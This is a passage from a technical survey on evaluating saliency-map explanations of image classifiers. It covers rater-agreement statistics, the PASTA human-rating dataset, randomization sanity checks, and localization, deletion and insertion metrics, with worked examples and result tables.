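Kendall's W measures how far m raters agree on the order of n maps. One adds up the ranks that each map received, and calculates S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

If three raters rank three maps identically, the maps' rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is (12 × 18)/(9 × 24) = 1. In the circle, every map has a total of 6, so S and W are both 0.

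W is also 0 if half the raters are dog breeders who all put A first, B second and C third, and the other half are members of the public who all choose the reverse order. The totals are equal again, even though each group agrees perfectly within itself. Publishing two rankings then makes more sense than averaging them.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when each rater has seen only some of the maps, which is common in large studies. It is

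α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same map and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study. For scores, disagreement usually means the squared difference. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. Treating the ranks in the circle as scores gives −0.33, because no two raters gave any map the same rank.

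Alpha depends on how much the maps differ as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters give the first map scores of 5 and 4, the second 3 and 3, and the third 1 and 2. The observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.67, the expected disagreement Dₑ is 4, and alpha is 0.83. If the scores are instead 5 and 4, 5 and 5, and 4 and 5, Dₒ is still 0.67, but Dₑ drops to 0.53 and alpha to −0.25. The raters disagree no more than before, but the scores now differ little from map to map. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters were careless or that the maps were about equally good.

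### The PASTA dataset

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes PASTA, the largest dataset of its kind, which covers 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six explain a decision with named concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Many of the methods were run on several networks, for a total of 46 combinations of method and network. For each image, raters saw explanations from about 21 of these combinations, or 21,100 explanations in total. Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 633,000 ratings.

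The table shows what each question asked and how closely a randomly chosen rater matched the most common score among the five:

| What raters judged | Rank correlation | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether the explanation matches how they would explain the label | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2. Whether they can trust it | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 3. Whether it is easy to understand | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 4. Whether people of any background or culture could understand it | 0.74 | 0.48 |
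| 5. How much it changes after a light alteration of the image that keeps the label | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 6. How much it changes after a strong alteration that changes the label | 0.79 | 0.30 |

A low score is good on question 5, because the explanation should not change if the decision doesn't, while a high score is good on question 6.

Raters agreed least on questions 3 and 4, which Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute to the subjectivity of these questions. Question 6 has the smallest squared difference in the table but a lower correlation than question 1, probably for the same reason as in the alpha example. Average scores on question 6 range only from 3.83 to 4.80 across the 46 combinations, so the differences to rank are small.

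These figures overstate how far raters agree with one another, because the most common score includes the rater's own vote. If five people each picked a score from 1 to 5 at random, a rater would still match the most common score about 46% of the time, whereas two random raters would match each other only 20% of the time. The researchers chose the most common score over the mean because raters often failed to reach a consensus, but this choice can hide a split. If the votes are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the most common score is 1, although the mean is 2.8 and three of the five raters scored the map 3 or higher.

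These ratings came from 24 people, who gave more than 26,000 each. The paper also lists each rater's task as 147 explanations, but that would yield only about 21,000 ratings in total, so it can't describe the whole study. The raters were all based in India and aged 19 to 37. They were trained in deep learning and explanation methods and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The eight earlier studies that Kazmierczak and colleagues list for comparison had between 46 and 241 participants, but none with a known sample count had more than 4,050 samples. PASTA therefore covers many explanations but provides much less evidence about people in general, which further ratings from the same 24 people would not change.

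### What PASTA's raters preferred

Raters generally preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts, except on question 6. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that laying a heatmap over a photograph makes changes in the explanation harder to notice, which is a disadvantage when the explanation is supposed to change.

It is much harder to say which saliency method they preferred, because the answer depends on the network. These are average scores on question 1 for three networks, ResNet50, which is convolutional, and ViT-B and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design:

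| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | not tested |

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the network's output score among parts of the image, and FullGrad combines gradients from the pixels and the layers inside the network. Grad-CAM scores higher than LIME on ResNet50 but lower on the other two networks. FullGrad has the highest score of all 46 combinations on ResNet50 and one of the lowest on ViT-B. A ranking of methods based on one network may therefore not hold for another.

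The favourite method also depends on how the ratings are combined. When the researchers counted how often each method appeared in a rater's top twelve, LIME and SHAP stood out, and the researchers name them in the paper's introduction as the kind of method people tend to prefer. But the average score for LIME on ResNet50 is below the overall mean of 2.83.

PASTA also shows that a validity threshold of 0.8 is demanding. FullGrad's average of 3.50 on ResNet50 becomes 0.63 when the scale is converted so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. No combination averages 0.8 or more on any of the first four questions. Individual maps may still reach it, since an average of 3.50 can include many 5s.

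### The question changes the answer

With a looser threshold of 0.6, or ε = 0.4, a combination needs an average above 3.4 to pass. Two of the 46 combinations pass on question 1 (whether the explanation matches the rater's own), and 29 pass on question 3 (whether it is easy to understand). The same raters scored the same explanations on both questions, but the overall mean is 2.83 on question 1 and 3.46 on question 3.

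The order of the methods changes much less between the two questions than the level of their scores. FullGrad on ResNet50 is at the top on both questions (tied on question 3), and a variant of Grad-CAM on ViT-B is at the bottom on both. Asking whether an explanation is "easy to understand" instead of whether it "matches my explanation" may therefore still identify the best method, but it may change the conclusion about whether a method is valid.

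Other changes in wording should also affect the order. Elisha and colleagues distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" A rater answering the first could reasonably prefer a map of the whole dog, while one answering the second could prefer a map of only the eyes and fur markings. If raters are told only to "rate this explanation", they may answer different questions, and their disagreement will look like noise.

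The choice of question can also be unfair to a method. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation normally explain the score of one class without comparing it to another. Asking raters whether such a map shows why a dog is not a shih-tzu tests the map on something it was not made to show. Elisha and colleagues argue that users rarely want to know only "Why this class?", which is a reason to change the maps along with the question. Researchers could measure how often the wording changes rankings by having people judge the same maps under both questions.

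### A small study

Most researchers who propose a new method can't collect hundreds of thousands of ratings. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained an image question-answering model to base its reasoning on the relevant regions of the image. A small study tested whether the model's saliency maps had improved, with 12 volunteers scoring maps for 10 examples on a scale of 1 to 5. The original model's maps averaged 3.6 and the retrained model's averaged 4.5. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores by the direction and relative size of their differences, gave p < 0.05.

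This is reasonable evidence that the volunteers preferred the new maps on these ten examples. With so few examples, much depends on how the researchers selected them, which the paper doesn't describe. The instructions also asked volunteers to give one score for several qualities, including whether the map was visually coherent, relevant to the question, and related to the model's reasoning and answer. A volunteer could give a higher score because the map looked tidier or because it fitted the answer better, and readers can't tell which from the average.

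The study also did not collect a human ranking in the sense used in Huang and colleagues' survey, because the two maps in each example explained decisions by two different models, which could reason differently and give different answers. A retrained model might get better scores because it relies on more sensible regions, even if the method for making the maps hasn't improved. The comparison suits Gong and colleagues' aim of improving the model, but it can't show which explanation method people prefer.

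### Raters and display

There is little direct evidence on whether experts and lay people rank maps differently. The 90 participants in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* were students and online workers with little or unknown background in AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the students and the online workers, but noted that machine-learning researchers might see the maps differently because they know more about how models behave.

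PASTA offers weak evidence for the opposite view. After the main task, 15 of the raters ranked the qualities they wanted in an explanation. They put trustworthiness first, with being simple yet informative close behind, and being understandable to everyone last. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that this fits an earlier survey of experts. But people who want the same qualities can still disagree about which map has them, and PASTA's raters had been trained enough that they were no longer typical lay people.

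There is better evidence on the effect of display style, because *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* tested it directly. The researchers took Grad-CAM maps that fitted an object imperfectly and drew them as heatmaps, as contour lines, or as masks that show some pixels and hide the rest. Each participant saw only one style. For each of 60 photographs, participants chose from nine versions of the map with different settings, such as the cut-off for the mask, and selected all those that captured the object well.

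Style made little difference when the map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, participants accepted more versions, but the increase was much steeper for heatmaps and contours than for masks. The researchers measured fit by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. For every 0.1 increase in this measure, participants accepted about 0.8 more heatmaps but only 0.4 more masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same map. The researchers interpret this to mean that people discount the dim parts of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every visible pixel the same weight.

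Participants were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges, and 2.41 when it missed most of the object. This preference probably favours methods that produce large soft blobs over methods that mark a few decisive pixels, regardless of which pixels the network used. The very small explanations of Chockler and colleagues would be at a disadvantage with such raters.

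## What a high human ranking says about the network

People rank maps without knowing what the network relied on, so a map that highlights the dog gets the same ranking whether the network used the dog or the snow. A high ranking shows that people find the map convincing, but it is much less clear what, if anything, it shows about the network.

### A false map that people like

Suppose a network labels the husky photograph "husky" because of the snow, but an explanation method produces a map that highlights the dog. Raters expect a husky's face and fur to identify it, so they give the map 0.9, which makes it valid with ε = 0.2 even though it is false. Someone who believed the map would expect the network to recognise a husky on a beach, but the network might well fail.

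Using more raters would not solve the problem, because it would only measure more precisely how much people like the map. Dog breeders would have no advantage either, since they know about huskies and not about this network.

The evidence a dog map provides about the network depends on the method that made it. Suppose half of all networks rely on the dog and half on the snow. If a method highlights the dog for 90% of the dog networks and 10% of the snow networks, a dog map raises the probability that the network relied on the dog from 50% to 90%. If the method highlights the dog for 90% of both, the probability stays at 50%. Raters would give the dog map 0.9 in either case, so their score adds no evidence about the network beyond the map itself.

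Choosing the top-ranked map can even make errors more likely. Suppose the network relies on the snow, and ten methods each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly highlighting the dog. A randomly chosen map is wrong 10% of the time. But if raters always prefer maps that highlight the dog to maps that highlight the snow, the top-ranked map is wrong whenever at least one of the ten highlights the dog, which happens 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. Real methods tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the rate would probably be lower than 65%, but still above 10%.

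The same preference helps when the network does rely on the dog, because raters then pick out the correct maps. Human ranking therefore works best for networks that behave as people expect and worst for those with hidden faults, which are often the reason for wanting an explanation.

### Randomizing the network

Researchers can check whether a method's maps depend on the network by damaging the network and making the maps again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map after each step. By the end, all the learned weights were gone, so a map that still looked the same could not have been showing what the network had learned.

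They ran this test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on smaller networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, so those methods failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, had helped Selvaraju and colleagues' online workers name the object more often, so a map can work well for people in one task and still fail this test.

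Other results were mixed. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image changes in steps from a blank baseline to the real photograph. Randomizing several blocks of layers scrambled which pixels its maps of a bird showed as counting for or against the label, but the bird's outline remained visible.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps of this network looked different from the originals but still marked most of the digit as important. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake Integrated Gradients maps of such a network for legitimate ones.

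"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the methods that failed its tests to an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to Guided Backpropagation's. Raters who like crisp outlines might rank an edge detector's picture of the husky highly, even though the picture would be the same for every network.

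Even in 2018, the verdict depended partly on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

### Disputes over the test

Later researchers accepted that maps should depend on the network but questioned whether the test measures this well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test's result depends on the images. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, a good method may highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network because there is nothing else to highlight.

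They therefore built tasks in which the right map was known in advance. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, which included espresso. It was about 77% accurate. In their example maps, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one.

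Another of their experiments resembles the husky problem. They added shapes to images of digits, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Guided Backpropagation can therefore produce different maps for networks that use different parts of the same image, at least on simple tasks. However, these two networks also output different kinds of label, whereas the dog network and the snow network both output "husky".

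Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that the test gives noisy explanations high scores. A method that ignored the network and drew random specks each time would score almost perfectly, because unrelated patterns of specks have almost no similarity. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

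The second problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part from the input up to some layer and g is the randomized part above it. If φ does not respond to a patch of the photograph, no g can make that patch matter, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. In their example, the surface of a lake stayed unimportant throughout. They also randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a network with connections that carry signals past each group of layers, and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map of a network that has changed little should also change little.

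Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the regions that each map marked as important and recording how the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below both in the randomization test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages maps over at least 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that a method gets less credit for noise. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

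q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the randomized network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. A higher q is supposed to mean a more faithful method.

Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on the entropy version. But a random map, which should always come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, across 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74, a fairly small improvement. Every method they tested changed to some extent, so they concluded that all of them pass a simple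 yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the network's weights.

### Recent results

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a full randomization of three networks and compares maps of 565 photographs before and after. The table gives results for two of the networks, VGG-16, which is convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The rank correlations are over pixels, and edge similarity compares the outlines visible in the maps:

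| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, edge similarity | ViT-B/16, rank correlation | ViT-B/16, edge similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 | not reported | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

LIME's edge similarity is high because its patches follow outlines in the image, regardless of the network. Randomizing the network changes the importance of the patches a lot but not their borders. A rater could therefore find LIME's map of a random network quite sensible, since it still follows the shape of the dog.

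*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, shows how much the choice of measure matters. After randomization, one method's maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, where 1 means the values are in the same proportions. But the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, which keeps cosine similarity high even when the important regions move.

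SmoothGrad's record has also become less favourable. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps changed substantially when they trained a network on shuffled labels. But when *FedXCrop* (2026) randomized the final layer of a crop-disease classifier, the new maps of 40 apple images had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only after the randomization reached earlier layers. This fits Hedström and colleagues' finding that gradient methods look worse once averaging removes some of their noise.

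Researchers still use the test, but they now draw weaker conclusions from it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both of the 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing may not even be necessary if the randomization barely changes what the network does. A method can also pass without being able to distinguish a dog network from a snow network, since its maps might change in irrelevant ways.

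Explanations of a network's parts, rather than its single decisions, have similar problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many simpler features. A second language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description identified text that activated the feature. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were similar whether its weights were trained or random, although the gap was larger for smaller models. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few specific words or word fragments, which are easy to describe. No people rated the explanations, but the result again shows that an explanation can score well without reflecting anything the network learned.

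### Whether plausibility should count

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation's appeal to people should count in its favour. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of quality. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones, and warns that choosing explanations by user preference may build people's cognitive biases into them and make the model less transparent.

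Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, go further and argue that plausibility should not be a goal of evaluation. When people explain decisions to each other, a plausible explanation usually suggests that the decision is sound, and an odd one is a warning. If a network labels a wolf "husky", a strange map might prompt the user to look again, but a method tuned to produce plausible maps would remove that warning. The danger is greatest if developers optimize maps only for predicted approval. Jin and colleagues do accept a smaller role for plausibility, which is to model how people interpret explanations when the aim is to make those explanations useful.

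Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) take the opposite position in *There is More to Attention*, their work on vision transformers. They argue in the supplement that measures of plausibility "should take precedence" over other criteria because people are the intended readers of the maps. In the introduction, they claim only that plausibility and faithfulness are equally important.

They measured plausibility using gaze records rather than ratings. For 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, they compared maps with records of where people had looked while identifying the architectural style. Their own class-specific method had a correlation of 0.49 with these records, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. It also came first on all five of their faithfulness metrics for that dataset, so both criteria favored the same method. The two criteria conflict in the husky case. People asked to identify the breed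 would probably look at the dog, so a map of the dog would match their gaze even if the network had used only the snow.

Ayyar and colleagues also write that plausibility metrics still give insight into the model's decision-making. That is true only if the method's maps depend on the network in the right way, which comparing them with people's gaze can't establish. Their point about readability is stronger, since a faithful map is of little use if nobody can interpret it.

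A middle view is that an explanation needs both properties. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should withhold its prediction and leave the decision to a person when it can't offer a good explanation. They work with tables of data, such as medical records, not images. In their main experiments, a good explanation had to be faithful, stable and plausible. They trained a second model, the rejector, to recognise explanations that fell short.

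The researchers measured how often the rejector ranked a good explanation above a bad one, where guessing would give 0.5. On a standard dataset about people's incomes, the rejector scored 0.94, while a version of the PASTA metric, which predicts human ratings, scored 0.58. But the rejector had an advantage because its inputs included measurements of faithfulness and stability, two properties that partly determined which explanations counted as good. The researchers also simulated the human judgements in this experiment.

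If each position is applied strictly to the husky photograph, they give these verdicts:

| The network relied on | The map highlights | Faithfulness only | Plausibility first | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | valid | valid | valid |
| Snow | Dog | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Snow | Snow | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Dog | Snow | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Huang and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusions as "plausibility first" if raters judge the map by whether it matches their idea of a husky.

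The snow network with a snow map is the hardest case. A user who only wants a reliable label is well served if the model withholds its answer and a person decides. A developer looking for faults needs to see the map, but would lose it under either position that requires plausibility. Judging by faithfulness alone therefore seems best for finding faults, provided the developer can read the map.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

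Even if a ranking is weak direct evidence about the network, people might still prefer the explanations that help them understand it most. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with classifiers for text and tabular data. In their study, 32 people with some training in computing or statistics made more than 2,100 predictions of what a classifier would do.

In one test, participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on new inputs without explanations. In the other, they saw an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicted how a change to the input would affect the output. The researchers compared participants' accuracy before and after seeing explanations. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

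Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME raised participants' accuracy on tabular data from about 71% to 82%, and explanations based on similar examples helped participants predict the effect of changes to the input. Participants' ratings did not predict which explanations would help. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a weak link between ratings and helpfulness, and it did not test saliency maps. Still, the result doesn't support using ratings in place of a test of understanding.

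*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied decisions about the fat content of meals. Some participants predicted what a simulated AI would answer, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The explanations gave either examples or general rules. Participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they made decisions with the AI's help.

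Results on the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task either. This complicates Hase and Bansal's finding, because they also measured understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. An explanation might help people predict a model's output without helping them decide when to follow its advice.

In Kares and colleagues' experiment on saliency maps, Grad-CAM improved participants' abilities the most, although satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between methods. Someone choosing a method by satisfaction alone would have had no reason to prefer it. Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either, since in some tasks heatmaps that ignore the classifier help users just as much.

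## How automatic metrics score a saliency map

Some automatic metrics compare a saliency map with an outline that a person drew around the object. Others alter the image and record how the network's class score changes. Still others measure only how simple or stable the map is. Using any of these metrics as a proxy for human rankings assumes that people prefer maps with the property it measures.

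### Localization

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in the map. If that pixel lies on an object of the right class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

In the pointing game, a map whose brightest pixel is on the husky's ear scores a hit even if the rest of the map covers the snow. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the game, also counted a point within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, so that coarse maps would not be at a disadvantage.

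Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, so always pointing at the centre scores well in the pointing game. On one standard set of photographs, this was right 69.5% of the time, while the plain gradient reached 79.3% at best. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, got 68.1% on one network, worse than the centre. The game is more informative on photographs with a small object and at least one object of another kind. On those, the centre scored 42.6% and the plain gradient up to 61.4%.

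Intersection over union takes the whole marked region into account. If M is the region the map marks and B is the region a person marked,

IoU = |M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|

A heatmap has no sharp edge, so researchers must choose a cut-off to get M. The 2016 paper kept pixels above some multiple of the map's mean and drew the tightest box around them. The multiple that worked best was 5 for the plain gradient but 1 for LRP, so a single cut-off for all methods would probably have disadvantaged some of them.

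In weakly supervised localization, a network trained only on labels has to locate the object, and researchers draw the box from its saliency map. They usually count the box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose the husky's box is 100 by 100 pixels and the map marks only the face, 40 by 40. IoU is 1,600/10,000 = 0.16, so the map fails, even if the face alone decided the label. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that overlaps of 49.9% and 1% both count as zero. By this measure, one method scored 92.14% on photographs of birds, but only 73.12% by plain IoU. A baseline that always marks the centre also does well here, scoring 52.5%, 59.7% and 45.8% on three datasets in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020).

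All these metrics give higher scores to maps that cover the object a person would draw a box around. Human raters may prefer such maps too, but if the network relied on snow in the background, a map that correctly marked the snow would score badly.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoid outlines altogether. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes, and check where the importance falls:

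precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the total positive importance on the two target photographs, and FP is the total positive importance on the other two. A map with 60 units on the cats and 20 on the cars has a precision of 0.75. A random map would get about 0.5. Some methods also give negative values to pixels that count against the class. For these methods, specificity is the share of importance on the other two photographs that is negative. On a mosaic, marking the snow behind a husky doesn't lower a map's score, because the snow is in the target photograph. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the network used the dog or the snow. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single important pixel in the right place would get a perfect score but wouldn't be useful to anyone.

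### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a metric that represents the classifier's view of the image instead of a person's, and proposed two. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and runs the network after every step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the class score should fall quickly. With n equal steps, and cₖ as the class score after step k, the area under the curve is

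area = (1/n) Σₖ (cₖ₋₁ + cₖ)/2

and lower is better. Suppose the husky photograph has four regions of equal size, and two maps rank them in opposite orders (the numbers are invented):

| Regions removed | Map A: face, body, snow, sky | Map B: sky, snow, body, face |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For map A the area is (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.075)/4, or about 0.32. For map B it is about 0.61, so map A is better.

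Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the empty image has the same fill as in the deletion test, map A's insertion curve is map B's deletion curve read backwards (0.05, 0.30, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90). Map A therefore scores 0.61 on insertion and map B scores 0.32. The two metrics agree here because the maps rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders, but in practice they often disagree.

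Neither metric uses human judgments, so they can approximate human rankings only if people prefer maps that mark the decisive pixels. This is likely when the network relies on the dog. If it relied on the snow, a map that ranked the snow highest would probably get the best deletion score but a poor human ranking.

The two metrics also suit different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, saw the same pattern on 5,000 photographs with the network ResNet50:

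| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.492 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.062 | 0.237 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.131 | 0.377 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the six methods tested, and Grad-CAM had the worst. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps adds no information about the network, yet it made their insertion score much better and their deletion score much worse. Score differences between methods that produce speckled maps and methods that produce smooth ones may therefore largely reflect texture.

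Speckled maps may do well on deletion because they mark the pixels where a small change disrupts the network most. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the class score fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients and then levelled off. The paper connects this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network.

Vandersmissen and Oramas also compared insertion and deletion scores within each method. After they aligned the two metrics so that higher meant better on both, the rank correlations were between −0.62 and −0.84. They concluded that the metrics encode opposite notions of a good explanation. But part of the effect may come from the photographs. If the network is very confident about a photograph, its class score probably stays higher in both tests, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. Pointing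 game scores had almost no correlation with either metric.

An older metric, average drop, changes the image only once. It multiplies the image x by the map S and measures the relative loss in the class score f:

drop = max(0, f(x) − f(S·x)) / f(x)

Average drop measures how much the network's confidence falls when the saliency map is used to mask the photograph. A low drop is meant to show that the map kept what matters. A map with only a few bright specks turns nearly the whole photograph black, so its drop can be high even if the specks mark the right pixels. The average drop was 97% for Integrated Gradients and 15% for Grad-CAM, and blurring the Integrated Gradients maps lowered their average drop to 59%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues no longer report average drop because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

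### Different maps with the same score

The deletion and insertion metrics use a saliency map only to set the order in which pixels are removed or added. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by comparing four versions of one map that differed in contrast but kept the same pixel order. The versions looked very different, but their deletion and insertion scores were identical.

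For the husky, a broad version of map A might give the face, body, snow and sky the values 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and a narrow version 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The first would show three bright regions and the second only a bright face. Both score 0.32 on deletion because they rank the regions in the same order. If raters prefer one of them, the deletion score cannot predict which.

Gomez and colleagues therefore proposed the deletion correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between each region's value in the map and the fall in the class score when that region is removed. For map A the falls are 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, so the correlation is 0.64 for the broad version and 0.96 for the narrow one. Across five explanation methods tested on photographs of birds, the average deletion correlation was only 0.32 to 0.57, and the average insertion correlation was slightly negative for every method.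 The brightness of a region in these maps is a weak guide to how much the region matters, although nobody had designed the methods with these correlations in mind.

Other metrics also use the map's values. The metric called faithfulness replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the pixel's importance with the change in the class score. Faithfulness correlation does the same with random groups of pixels, adding up the importance in each group. Infidelity measures the size of the error instead:

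infidelity = average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the map, written as a list of importance values, and I is a random change subtracted from the image. The map implies that the class score falls by I·φ. If the implied fall is 0.3 and the real fall is 0.5, the squared error is 0.04, and a lower error is better.

### What replaces the missing pixels

A metric that removes pixels from a photograph has to replace them with something, and the result rarely resembles anything in the training data. Gomez and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of whole and masked photographs, and found that they were already far apart when 40% of the image was masked. The representations of blurred photographs stayed somewhat closer to those of unaltered ones. The class score may therefore fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, and not because it has lost important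 evidence.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each metric. They started insertion from a blurred image because the network might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour because a good classifier can often predict the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The starting image can strongly affect the results. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for 2,000 photographs. On one network a random baseline scored 0.233, better than the occlusion method's 0.154. The paper gives insertion less weight than deletion because the insertion score depends largely on the early steps, when the images are still nearly blank and far from the real photograph.

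Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing parts of breast MRI scans. Their classifier was a transformer, which allowed them to use attention masking. This method leaves a patch out of the network's calculation, so nothing has to replace it. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and for two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM:

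| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

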